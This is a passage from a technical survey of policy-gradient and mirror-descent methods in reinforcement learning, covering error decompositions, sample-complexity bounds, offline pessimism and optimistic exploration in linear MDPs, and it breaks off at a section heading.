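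The first part remains even with unlimited data, because the features may be unable to represent the Q-values. It depends on the transfer error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}$, a bound on $L_t(w_t^\star;d^\star)$, where $d^\star$ draws states as the comparator visits them and actions uniformly. The transfer error measures how well weights fitted to the agent's data predict values in the comparator's states. The second part is sampling error, which shrinks with more data. It depends on the excess risk $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$, a bound on $L_t(w_t;d_t)-L_t(w_t^\star;d_t)$.

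Both parts involve a distribution shift, which can affect them very differently. Suppose a single weight has to fit an action's value in two states, with the feature equal to 1 in both. The true value is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. State 1 supplies 99% of the data, while the comparator is always in state 2. The weight that best fits the data is 0.01. Its mean squared error is 0.0099 on the data but 0.98 in state 2. But if sampling noise moves the weight from 0.01 to 0.02, the prediction changes by 0.01 in both states.

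The relative condition number measures how much the shift can magnify sampling error:

$$\kappa=\max_w\frac{w^\top\Sigma_{d^\star}w}{w^\top\Sigma_\nu w},\qquad\Sigma_\upsilon=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\upsilon}\big[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\big].$$

$\kappa$ is 1 in the example, and in general it is small when the starting pairs cover every direction in feature space that the comparator uses, even if they miss most of its states. Agarwal and colleagues prove that there is always a $\nu$ with $\kappa\le d$ that uses at most $d^2$ state-action pairs. Constructing this $\nu$ requires only the features, not the transitions or the comparator, but the agent must be able to start runs from the chosen pairs. For features of length at most 1, the course slides *Policy Gradients* use a cruder upper bound on $\kappa$, one over the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\nu$.

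No such geometric argument covers the transfer error, because the part of the Q-values that the features cannot represent can have any shape. In general, the transfer error is at most the error on the data times the largest ratio of $d^\star$ to $d_t$, which was 100 in the example. The transfer error is zero for tabular softmax policies. It is also zero for linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, because every policy's Q-values are then linear in the features too.

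### Convergence with estimated values

With a step size tuned to $T$, Agarwal and colleagues' Theorem 20 bounds the expected gap of the best policy in the sequence by

$$\frac{BW}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln A}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{4A\,\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{\sqrt{4A\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The number of states does not appear in the bound. The condition number involves only one comparator, whereas the original analysis of Politex requires every policy's data to cover the feature space.

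Theorem 29 gives a similar bound for ordinary NPG with any smooth policy class, including suitable neural networks:

$$\frac{W}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\beta\ln A}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Directly fitting advantages removes the factor $4A$ from the error terms. The regression features are now the gradients $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t$, which change with the policy, so the condition number has to stay small throughout training.

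Both theorems give a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ instead of the $1/T$ of exact tabular NPG, because the proof of the $1/T$ rate requires every update to raise the value in every state. A fit that is good on average can still be wrong in some states, and an update based on it can lower the value there. The term $\eta\beta W^2/2$ then adds up over the updates, as in the generic Hedge bound.

The general theorem also gives a much worse bound than the exact analysis when the estimates have no error. With $\gamma=0.9$, 100 states and 10 actions, the vector of advantages can have length 316. Theorem 29 then guarantees an error of 0.1 after 4.6 billion updates, compared with 2,000 in the exact analysis.

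### How much data the bound requires

To estimate a Q-value, the agent starts from a state-action pair drawn from $\nu$ and follows its policy. At each step, it continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise selects the current pair as its sample. It then keeps following the policy, stopping with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, and adds up the rewards without discounting. The reward $h$ steps later is included with probability $\gamma^h$, so the total equals the Q-value on average. Each sample takes $2/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average and is used for one stochastic gradient step in the regression.

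With $N$ such steps per policy update, Corollary 26 replaces the middle term of Theorem 20 with

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\kappa A\,BW(BW+1)}{(1-\gamma)^4}}\;\frac{1}{N^{1/4}}.$$

This example uses $\gamma=0.9$, 10 actions, $B=1$, $W=10$ and $\kappa=10$. Features of length 1 need weights of length at least 10 to represent a Q-value of 10. Reducing each term to 0.1 requires the following.

| Term | Requirement |
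|---|---|
| Optimisation | 4.6 million policy updates |
| Sampling | 8 × 10²¹ regression steps per update |
| Transfer error | at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or a typical error of 0.0016 in the Q-values |

The agent would take about $7\times10^{29}$ steps in total. The sampling term alone exceeds 10, the largest possible gap, until $N$ reaches about $8\times10^{13}$.

These numbers can't be used to plan an experiment or predict how long the algorithm takes in practice. The bound is useful because it shows which quantities can make learning hard, and that the resources needed grow at most polynomially in all of them. It also shows that small *average* errors are enough, which regression can deliver, whereas the classical bounds for approximate policy iteration involve the largest error over all states.

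Much of the huge sample requirement comes from the proof. Its last line replaces $BW+1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 here, with the simpler but larger $(BW+1)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 110, and this multiplies $N$ by 30. The main problem is that the proof uses a general bound for stochastic gradient steps, under which the excess risk falls only like $1/\sqrt N$. Since the value gap depends on the square root of the excess risk, halving the sampling term requires 16 times as much data.

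Least squares uses the curvature of the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues note that its excess risk is of order $d/N$ under further conditions. A lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\nu$ is enough to satisfy them. With 10 features and a noise variance of 100 in the sampled returns, the number of samples needed per update drops to about $4\times10^{10}$, ignoring constants.

The number of updates can also fall. In *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log-Linear Policies*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2022) treat Q-NPG as policy mirror descent with approximate Q-values and increase the step size by a factor of at least $1/\gamma$ at each update. The gap then shrinks geometrically until it reaches a level determined by the errors. If the transfer error is zero, the amount of data needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ grows as follows, up to logarithmic factors.

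| Analysis | Updates | Samples per update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, gradient steps | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ |
| Agarwal and colleagues, least squares | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Yuan and colleagues | ln(1/ε) | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

The faster rate makes the guarantee more sensitive to error. Yuan and colleagues' error floor is about $\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\rho}$ times that of Theorem 20, where $C$ is the mismatch coefficient and $C_\rho$ is a similar coefficient for the learner's own visits. With $\gamma=0.9$, $C=20$ and $C_\rho=1$, the factor is 200, so a transfer error that adds 0.1 to the bound of Theorem 20 adds about 20 to theirs, which is twice the largest possible gap. They also prove a $1/T$ rate for large constant steps, with the same floor.

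### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn from existing data, such as records of past medical treatments, and can't test its new policies by running them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains how mirror descent still works if the agent evaluates its policies pessimistically.

A choice between two actions shows why pessimism helps. Suppose the data contain 10,000 trials of the first action, with an average reward of 0.8, and two trials of the second, both with a reward of 1. The second action has the higher average, but its 95% lower confidence bound is 0.13, compared with 0.79 for the first. An agent that maximises the lower bound picks the first action. Its expected reward can fall short of the best action's only by as much as it underestimates the best action, so it doesn't matter how uncertain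 the other actions are.

For longer problems, Jiang and Xie use a version of the performance difference lemma that holds for any function $f$, not just for the true Q-values. Write $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ under $\pi$'s action probabilities, and let $\mathcal T_tf(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s',\pi_t)]$. The difference $f-\mathcal T_tf$ is the Bellman error, which is zero everywhere only if $f=Q^{\pi_t}$. With $\mathbb{E}_t$ as the average over the states and actions of $\pi_t$, the lemma is

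$$V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\star[f(s,\pi^\star)-f(s,\pi_t)]}_{\text{regret}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\star[\mathcal T_tf-f]}_{\text{error, comparator's states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[f-\mathcal T_tf]}_{\text{error, learner's states}}\Big).$$

The last term is a problem because the learner's policy may visit states for which there are no data. It equals $1-\gamma$ times the difference between the estimated and true starting value of $\pi_t$, so it cannot be positive if the estimate is pessimistic. The algorithm that uses this fact is pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021. It starts from the uniform policy and repeats two steps:

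1. Among all candidate functions whose estimated squared Bellman error on the data is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$, choose the one that gives $\pi_t$ the lowest starting value. Call it $f_t$.
2. Update every state with Hedge, using $f_t(s,\cdot)$ as the rewards.

At the end, the agent picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each run. Its expected gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}}+\frac{\sqrt{2C_D\,\varepsilon_0}}{1-\gamma},$$

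where $C_D$ is the largest ratio between the comparator's occupancy of a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. The first term is the generic Hedge bound for exact values. The tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ is inversely proportional to the number of recorded transitions, apart from a logarithmic factor for the number of candidate functions and policies.

The data only have to cover the comparator policy well. If they don't cover the optimal policy, the guarantee still holds against the best policy they cover. For linear function classes, Jiang and Xie show that it is enough to cover the comparator's *average* feature vector, which is a weaker condition than a small $\kappa$.

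The proof also assumes Bellman completeness, which means that applying $\mathcal T_t$ to a candidate function always gives another candidate. Adding more functions can break this condition, so a larger class isn't always safer. Step 1 is hard to carry out with neural networks, since estimating the Bellman error requires a second optimisation inside the first.

### When states share parameters

PSPI builds its policy from the sum of all past value functions, but in practice, offline algorithms often train a separate policy network, especially for continuous actions. Jiang and Xie described handling such standalone policy classes efficiently as an open problem. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) solve part of it in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*.

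Changing a shared parameter changes the policy in many states at once, a difficulty they call contextual coupling. Take a one-step problem with two states. Left earns 1 in state 1, right earns 1 in state 2, and the other actions earn nothing. The policy has one parameter, which sets the same probability $p$ of going left in both states. The data cover all four state-action pairs equally.

If every run starts in state 1, the policy should go left, and its regret per round is $1-p$. If every run starts in state 2, it should go right, and its regret per round is $p$. An algorithm that uses only the data and the Q-values at the recorded states behaves identically in both cases. The two regrets add to 1, so the average regret is at least ½ in at least one case, however long the algorithm runs.

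Li and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a broad class of algorithms, with unlimited data and exact Q-values. An algorithm that used the starting distribution could easily solve the one-step example, but in longer problems the right weights also depend on which states the comparator visits later, which is unknown. Low average regret on the data doesn't help, because negative regret in one state can offset positive regret in another.

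The solution starts from the NPG regret lemma, which reduces the problem to making $\mathrm{err}_t$ small. The first method uses least squares on the offline data to fit the advantages implied by $f_t$, with $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t$ as features. Squared errors are never negative, so they cannot cancel between states. A mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data therefore adds at most $\sqrt{C_D\,\varepsilon}$ to the average regret. In the two-state example, state 1 requires an update direction of +1 and state 2 requires −1, so no single direction gives a small error. The theorem assumes that the policy class can fit the advantages, so the impossibility result does not apply.

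The second method minimises the worst average error over all reweightings of the data with weights up to $C_D$. Its remaining error is never larger than the least-squares bound, but it needs a fairly accurate value of $C_D$. If the data come from the comparator, the update only has to match an average, and it typically moves the policy in the same direction as behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions. In a test on one simple MDP with such data, this method approached the comparator's performance, while least squares levelled off at a worse policy.

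Li and colleagues also replace $\ln A$ in the bound for PSPI with the initial KL divergence from the comparator. This extends the guarantee to continuous actions, for which $\ln A$ is infinite. The divergence is finite for suitable Gaussian policies, but infinite for a comparator that always picks a single action in a given state.

### Convergence without a good fit in every state

A different approach drops the requirement that the update resemble Hedge in each state. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, study an agent that can collect new data and chooses its next policy from a class $\Pi$:

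$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_t}_\rho}\Big[\langle Q^{\pi_t}(s,\cdot),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rangle-\frac1\eta B_\psi\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s);\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

They assume that gradient domination, the property behind the bounds for ordinary policy gradient, holds *within the class*, with a constant $C_\Pi$ and a possible extra error $\varepsilon_\Pi$. This replaces the assumption of a small transfer error. Both the gap and the predicted gain are then relative to other policies in the class. The proof weights changes in the policy at each state by how often the current policy visits that state, which keeps the number of states out of the bound.

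With exact values and the squared-distance penalty, the gap after $T$ updates is at most of order $C_\Pi^2A^{3/2}/((1-\gamma)^3T^{2/3})+\varepsilon_\Pi$. With the KL penalty, the exponent of $T$ drops from 2/3 to 2/7. Ignoring constants, with $\gamma=0.9$, 10 actions, $C_\Pi=1$ and $\varepsilon_\Pi=0$, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 180 million updates with squared distance and $2\times10^{19}$ with KL. Since these are only upper bounds, KL may not actually be slower. With estimated values, the error term also grows with $T$, so longer runs need more accurate estimates.

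Sherman and colleagues give a small MDP with log-linear policies in which the new condition holds with $C_\Pi=1$ and no error, so the method converges to the best policy in the class. The transfer error in this MDP is large, and the error floor in an earlier theorem by Yuan and colleagues is at least ten times the largest possible value. However, the new theorem requires $\Pi$ to be convex, meaning that averaging the action probabilities of two policies in the class gives another policy in the class. Classes of neural network policies are generally not convex.

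## What must be added when the agent has to explore?

A no-regret learner in every state doesn't explore by itself, because it treats the value estimates it receives as correct. The usual remedy, called optimism, is to add a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent has rarely tried. Regret then has two main parts, the learners' own regret and the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, and both grow only like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes.

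### A chain with a reward at the far end

In the earlier problem, an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it goes on, rather than quits, at every decision. With 20 decisions, an agent following the uniform policy earns the reward about once in a million episodes. Until it first does, every return it observes is zero, so all its Q-value estimates are zero. Because the estimates are the same for both actions, the learners keep the probabilities at ½.

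Each learner has a regret of exactly zero when measured by these estimates. But the cumulative regret after 10,000 episodes is almost 10,000, unless the agent finds the reward by chance, which has a probability of about 1%. By the performance difference lemma, half of the gap comes from the last decision, which the agent reaches about once in 524,000 episodes. The problem could get worse if quitting early gave a small reward, because the learners would then move towards quitting.

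NPG with exact advantages works here because it is given the value of continuing at the last decision, even if the agent never gets there. When the advantages are estimated from the agent's own runs, standard policy gradient methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, according to *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020).

### Splitting the regret

Let $\hat Q_{k,h}$ be the agent's estimate of its Q-values at step $h$ of episode $k$, and let $\hat V_{k,h}(s)$ be the average of $\hat Q_{k,h}(s,a)$ under the current policy $\pi_k$. The one-step error compares an estimate with the true reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

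$$\delta_{k,h}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\hat V_{k,h+1}(s')\big]-\hat Q_{k,h}(s,a).$$

It is positive when the estimate is too low. For any policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi_1(s_1)-\hat V_{k,1}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_h(a\mid s_h)-\pi_{k,h}(a\mid s_h)\big)\hat Q_{k,h}(s_h,a)+\delta_{k,h}(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The proof starts with the gap $V^\pi_h(s)-\hat V_{k,h}(s)$ in one state. Part of this gap comes from the difference in action probabilities, which gives the inner sum. The rest is the average of $Q^\pi_h-\hat Q_{k,h}$ under $\pi$, and this difference equals $\delta_{k,h}$ plus the expected gap at the next step. Repeating the argument until the episode ends gives the formula.

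Now apply the formula once to the comparator $\pi^\star$ and once to $\pi_k$ itself, for which the inner sum is zero. Subtracting the two results and adding up the episodes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V^{\pi^\star}_1-V^{\pi_k}_1\big)=\underbrace{\sum_{k,h}\mathbb E_\star\Big[\sum_a(\pi^\star_h-\pi_{k,h})\hat Q_{k,h}\Big]}_{\text{mirror descent regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k,h}\mathbb E_\star[\delta_{k,h}]}_{\text{error, comparator's states}}-\underbrace{\sum_{k,h}\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[\delta_{k,h}]}_{\text{error, agent's states}}.$$

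In the chain, the whole regret sits in the middle term. The agent can't make this term small by collecting data, because it doesn't know where the comparator goes. But the term does no harm if it is negative, and that only requires estimates that are never too low. Suppose the agent adds a bonus $b_{k,h}(s,a)$ that is at least as large as its possible estimation error. Then $-2b_{k,h}\le\delta_{k,h}\le0$, and the cumulative regret is at most

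$$\text{mirror descent regret}\;+\;2\sum_{k,h}\mathbb E_{\pi_k}\big[b_{k,h}(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The bonuses now contribute to the regret only where the agent itself goes, and each visit provides data that shrink them. In offline learning with pessimistic estimates, the two error terms swap roles.

### Why both parts grow like √K

The estimates lie between 0 and $H$, so Hedge's bound, added up over the $H$ steps, limits the mirror descent regret to $H^2\sqrt{K\ln A/2}$.

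Suppose the $n$-th visit to a state-action pair has a bonus of $c/\sqrt n$, which shrinks at the same rate as the usual error of an average. The bonuses of $N$ visits add up to at most $2c\sqrt N$. At each step of the episode, the $K$ visits are spread over at most $SA$ pairs, and this bound is largest when they are spread evenly. Over the $H$ steps, the bonuses therefore sum to at most $2cH\sqrt{SAK}$.

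In the chain, the agent can cap its estimates at 1 and use $c=1$, because it learns an action's full immediate effect from one try. Suppose it has quit 24 times in some state, and that going on leads to a state where it has never gone on. Its estimate for quitting is then 0.2. Its estimate for going on is at least ½, because the learner in the next state still gives probability ½ to an untried action with an estimate of 1. The learner in the current state therefore shifts towards going on.

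There are only two state-action pairs per step, so the two bounds add up to about $125\sqrt K$, and the average gap after a million episodes is at most 0.125. A chain of 40 decisions doubles the bound. Without bonuses, the first success on that chain would take about $10^{12}$ episodes.

### Optimistic PPO

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization*, turned this argument into an algorithm called OPPO, an optimistic variant of the deep learning method proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of each transition:

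$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\psi(s,a,s')^\top\theta_h.$$

Later papers call this a linear mixture MDP. The agent doesn't know the vectors $\theta_h$, but it sees the full reward function of each step after acting. The rewards may also change between episodes.

Each episode has four parts:

1. *Update.* Apply Hedge in every state, $\pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{k-1,h}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\hat Q_{k-1,h}(s,a)}$, and run the new policy for one episode.

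2. *Evaluation.* Work backwards from the last step, with $\hat V_{k,H+1}=0$. Define $\phi_{k,h}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\psi(s,a,s')\hat V_{k,h+1}(s')$. The expected value of the next state is then exactly $\phi_{k,h}(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, so the agent can estimate $\theta_h$ by regression on past episodes:
$$w_{k,h}=\arg\min_w\sum_{i<k}\big(\hat V_{i,h+1}(s_{i,h+1})-\phi_{i,h}(s_{i,h},a_{i,h})^\top w\big)^2+\|w\|^2.$$

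3. *Bonus.* Let $\Lambda_{k,h}$ be the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi_{i,h}\phi_{i,h}^\top$ over the past visits, and set
$$b_{k,h}(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi_{k,h}(s,a)^\top\Lambda_{k,h}^{-1}\phi_{k,h}(s,a)}.$$

4. *Estimate.* Set $\hat Q_{k,h}=r_{k,h}+\phi_{k,h}^\top w_{k,h}+b_{k,h}$ and clip it to the range from 0 to $H-h+1$.

The bonus is large when the features point in a direction that past data have rarely covered. It generalises the bonus based on counts. If every pair had its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the others, the square root would be $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ visits.

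The regression is reliable because the agent computes $\hat V_i$ from episodes before $i$. This fixes $\hat V_i$ before the next state in episode $i$ is drawn, so the errors average out. Cai and colleagues prove that with $\beta$ of order $H\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, the bonus exceeds the estimation error everywhere with high probability.

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the bonuses. Adding a visit's $\phi\phi^\top$ to $\Lambda$ multiplies its determinant by $1+\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$. The determinant can only grow polynomially in $K$, so the terms $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$, each capped at 1, sum to order $d\ln K$ over all episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their square roots sum to at most order $\sqrt{dK\ln K}$. The table omits constants and logarithms.

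| Part of OPPO's regret | Order |
|---|---|
| Mirror descent regret | $H^2\sqrt K$ |
| Error in the comparator's states | at most 0 |
| Bonuses on the agent's path | $dH^2\sqrt K$ |
| Luck in the realised states and actions | $H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ |

The last row is there because the lemma covers the states the agent visited, whereas the decomposition uses expectations. The total is of order $dH^2\sqrt K$. With fixed rewards, a policy drawn at random from the sequence has an expected gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after about $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For $H=10$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^8$ episodes.

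The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the algorithm has to compute $\phi_{k,h}$ by summing over all possible next states. For a problem without special structure, $d$ is also as large as $S^2A$.

### Why linear MDPs are harder

Most later work uses the linear MDP, in which $P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$ and the rewards are linear in $\phi$. Neither this model nor the previous one is a special case of the other. A linear MDP has $d$ unknown numbers for each next state, which is too many to learn when there are many states, so the agent instead fits the expected value of the next state as a linear function of $\phi(s,a)$.

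The agent evaluates its current $\hat V_{k,h+1}$ on old next states, but it computed $\hat V_{k,h+1}$ from the same data, so the errors may not average out. A standard remedy is to prove the error bound for every value function the algorithm could produce. This works for greedy policies, which depend only on the latest estimate. But a Hedge policy depends on the sum of all past estimates, and when each is clipped separately, the set of possible value functions becomes too large. Cai and colleagues ran into this problem in the first version of their paper and fixed it by changing the model.

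### Fresh data

*Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient* (Liu, Weisz and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by discarding old data. The algorithm makes $T$ policy updates. After every $m$ updates, it collects $N$ new episodes with the current policy and estimates values from these alone. It also splits each batch into $H$ parts, one per step, so that the regression at step $h$ is independent of the value estimate for step $h+1$. This independence allows a bonus smaller than the usual one by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

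The same decomposition bounds the average gap by a constant times

$$\frac{H\ln A}{\eta T}+\eta H^3+\sqrt{\frac{d^2H^3}{N}},$$

up to logarithms. The first two terms are the mirror descent regret, and the third is the cost of the bonuses. Reducing each to $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^4\ln A/\varepsilon^2$ updates and $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes per batch. With a new batch for every update, the total is of order $d^2H^7/\varepsilon^4$. Liu and colleagues believe that this is the first polynomial guarantee for a purely on-policy method that has to explore.

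Using each batch for several updates saves data. One update changes the log-probability of an action by at most $\eta H$, so $m$ updates change the log-probability of a whole episode by at most $\eta mH^2$. If this is at most 1, each episode's probability under the new policy is within a constant factor of its probability under the old one, so the batch is still usable. The agent can therefore make about $H/\varepsilon$ updates per batch, which lowers the total to $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. For $H=10$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is still $10^{11}$ episodes.

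### Shrinking the features

Reusing all the data requires a policy with a short description. Without clipping, the sum of past estimates would have a short description, but the estimates could become very large. Cassel and Rosenberg (2024) explain in *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* that the fitted transition probabilities of a linear MDP can be negative or add up to more than 1, and the resulting errors can grow exponentially with $H$.

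An earlier method by Sherman and colleagues first runs a warm-up phase that explores without looking at rewards, then sets the estimates to zero in the few places the warm-up could hardly reach. This can waste a lot of exploration. Suppose the first action leads to one of two separate sub-problems, and for the first half of the episode, the first sub-problem gives a reward of 1 per step while the second gives none. The second can't yield more total reward than the first, but the warm-up explores both fully.

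Cassel and Rosenberg instead multiply each feature vector by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\bar\phi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\,\sigma\big(\ln K-\beta_w\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\big),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\quad\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

The factor is close to 1 for well-explored pairs and close to 0 for uncertain ones. Because the problem is stated in losses, shrinking the features reduces both the loss and the chance of incurring later losses. In terms of rewards, an uncertain action leads with some probability to a state that gives the maximum reward for the rest of the episode. The changed problem is therefore never worse than the real one, so the comparison with the optimal policy remains optimistic. The estimates also stay below $2H$ in magnitude without clipping.

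The algorithm changes the factors and the matrix in the bonus only when the determinant of some $\Lambda_h$ has doubled, and then resets the policy to uniform. Between resets, each estimate is a linear function of $\bar\phi$ plus the same bonus, so the algorithm can represent their sum with just one weight vector per step and a count of the estimates.

The regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, compared with $\sqrt{d^4H^7K}$ for the best earlier policy optimisation method. With $H=d=10$, this is 100 times smaller. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $10^9$ in the running example. Optimistic NPG needs fewer episodes only when $d$ exceeds $H^2/\varepsilon$, which is 1,000 here.

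### Covering the state space with past policies

PC-PG, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, builds the broad starting distribution that policy gradient methods need from its own past policies, which together form a policy cover. To start a run, the agent picks one of these policies at random and follows it for a random number of steps. Each round has three parts:

1. Estimate which feature directions the cover has reached.
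2. Give a bonus of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible value, to every action whose features the cover has barely reached, and no bonus to the others.
3. Run NPG from the cover with these bonuses, and add the resulting policy to the cover.

Keeping the old policies prevents the agent from forgetting how to get back to the edge of the explored region. But running NPG to completion in every round takes many samples. Liu and colleagues put the sample complexity at order $1/\varepsilon^{11}$ times a polynomial in $d$, and report $d^3/\varepsilon^3$ for a more complicated successor by Zanette and colleagues.

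PC-PG's main advantage is that it tolerates a wrong model. If the agent treats similar states as identical, earlier guarantees depend on the worst error this causes anywhere, while PC-PG's depends on the average error over the states the comparator visits. More generally, its guarantee needs only a small transfer error.

*Exploration-Enhanced Politex* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazić and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the agent is given one exploratory policy that covers all feature directions, rather than requiring every policy to cover them. The agent follows this policy for a short stretch, takes a random action, and then runs its current policy to measure the return. Repeating this gives accurate value estimates across the states the exploratory policy visits, without exploration bonuses. The regret after $T$ time steps is of order $T^{4/5}+\varepsilon_0T$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error of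 the features. Over a million steps, the first term is about 63,000, twice the corresponding term for the original Politex. The analysis still assumes uniform mixing.

### Policies with their own parameters

Optimistic NPG never stores its policy directly. To choose an action, it has to evaluate all past value estimates, because the clipped estimates can't be merged. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Asad and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an explicit log-linear policy. After each Hedge update, a regression finds the policy parameters whose logits (the exponents in the softmax) best match those produced by the update.

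They also replace the bonus with noise. Their critic, which estimates values, runs gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, a method called Langevin Monte Carlo. The estimates vary more where data are scarce, and this randomness makes them optimistic enough for the proof. If the policy features can represent the estimated Q-values well enough, the algorithm needs order $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes with fresh data and $1/\varepsilon^2$ when it reuses old data. An extension to Atari games performed comparably to PPO and DQN.

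| Method | Main assumption | Data for gap ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | linear mixture MDP, rewards revealed | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | sums over all next states |
| PC-PG | linear MDP or small transfer error | poly$(d)/\varepsilon^{11}$ samples | reruns past policies |
| Optimistic NPG | linear MDP | $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^3$ episodes | evaluates all past estimates for each action |
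| Cassel and Rosenberg | linear MDP | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | merges past estimates into a few numbers |
| Explicit actor (Lin and colleagues) | linear MDP, expressive policy features | order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | one parameter vector per step |
| Exploration-enhanced Politex | given explorer, uniform mixing | order $1/\varepsilon^5$ steps, plus an error of order $\varepsilon_0$ | sums past weight vectors |

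### Comparison with value-based methods

Value-based methods estimate optimistic Q-values and always take the action with the highest estimate. The mirror descent term in the regret decomposition is then never positive, so only the bonuses remain, and cautious updates don't improve the bound when rewards are fixed. Cai and colleagues point out that with known Q-values, greedy updates reach the optimal policy within $H$ episodes. But when the agent has to estimate values, no method can achieve regret better than $\sqrt K$ in general, and the mirror descent term that cautious updates add doesn't change the order of the bound.

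The regret bound for Cassel and Rosenberg's method matches that of a standard value-based method for linear MDPs, and is a factor of $\sqrt{Hd}$ above the lower bound of $\sqrt{d^2H^3K}$. More refined value-based methods have since come closer to the lower bound. Ignoring factors of $H$, Liu and colleagues report that the best computationally efficient value-based methods need $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes plus a term of at least $d^4/\varepsilon$. Optimistic NPG needs $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, which is fewer only when $d$ is larger than about $1/\varepsilon$.

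Policy-based methods are more general. Hedge's guarantee also covers rewards that change between episodes, PC-PG tolerates models that are wrong in places the comparator rarely visits, and standard value-based methods cannot handle some objectives. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies agents that maximise a concave function $F$ of the occupancy measure. One example is the entropy of the agent's visits, which is higher when the agent spreads them more evenly over the state space. No fixed reward function expresses this goal, and the best policy may have to be random.

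Concavity turns the problem back into one about rewards. Let $\mu_k$ be the occupancy measure of $\pi_k$ over state-action pairs, and use the gradient $\nabla F(\mu_k)$ as a reward function. Since a concave function lies below its tangents,

$$F(\mu^\star)-F(\mu_k)\le\langle\nabla F(\mu_k),\,\mu^\star-\mu_k\rangle,$$

and the right side is the ordinary value gap between $\pi^\star$ and $\pi_k$ under these rewards. For entropy, a pair with occupancy 0.01 has a reward of about 3.6, and a pair with occupancy 0.5 has about −0.3. The rewards change whenever the policy does, which Hedge can handle.

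The agent also has to estimate its own occupancy measure. It can average the features over fresh episodes, with a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. Reusing old episodes through a further regression lowers this to order $1/\varepsilon^2$ but adds an error from the limits of the policy class. The second result also holds for linear MDPs. Both rates depend on $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the explicit actor's rates for ordinary rewards.

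## Can the online learner choose a whole policy instead of one action per state?

An online learner can choose a whole policy in each round if the problem can be written with a linear or convex objective. Occupancy measures make this possible. For long episodes, they give better regret bounds than using one learner per state, but each update is harder to compute. Two other reductions avoid that computation by using a simulator or an expert who can say what to do in any state.

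### Policies as flows

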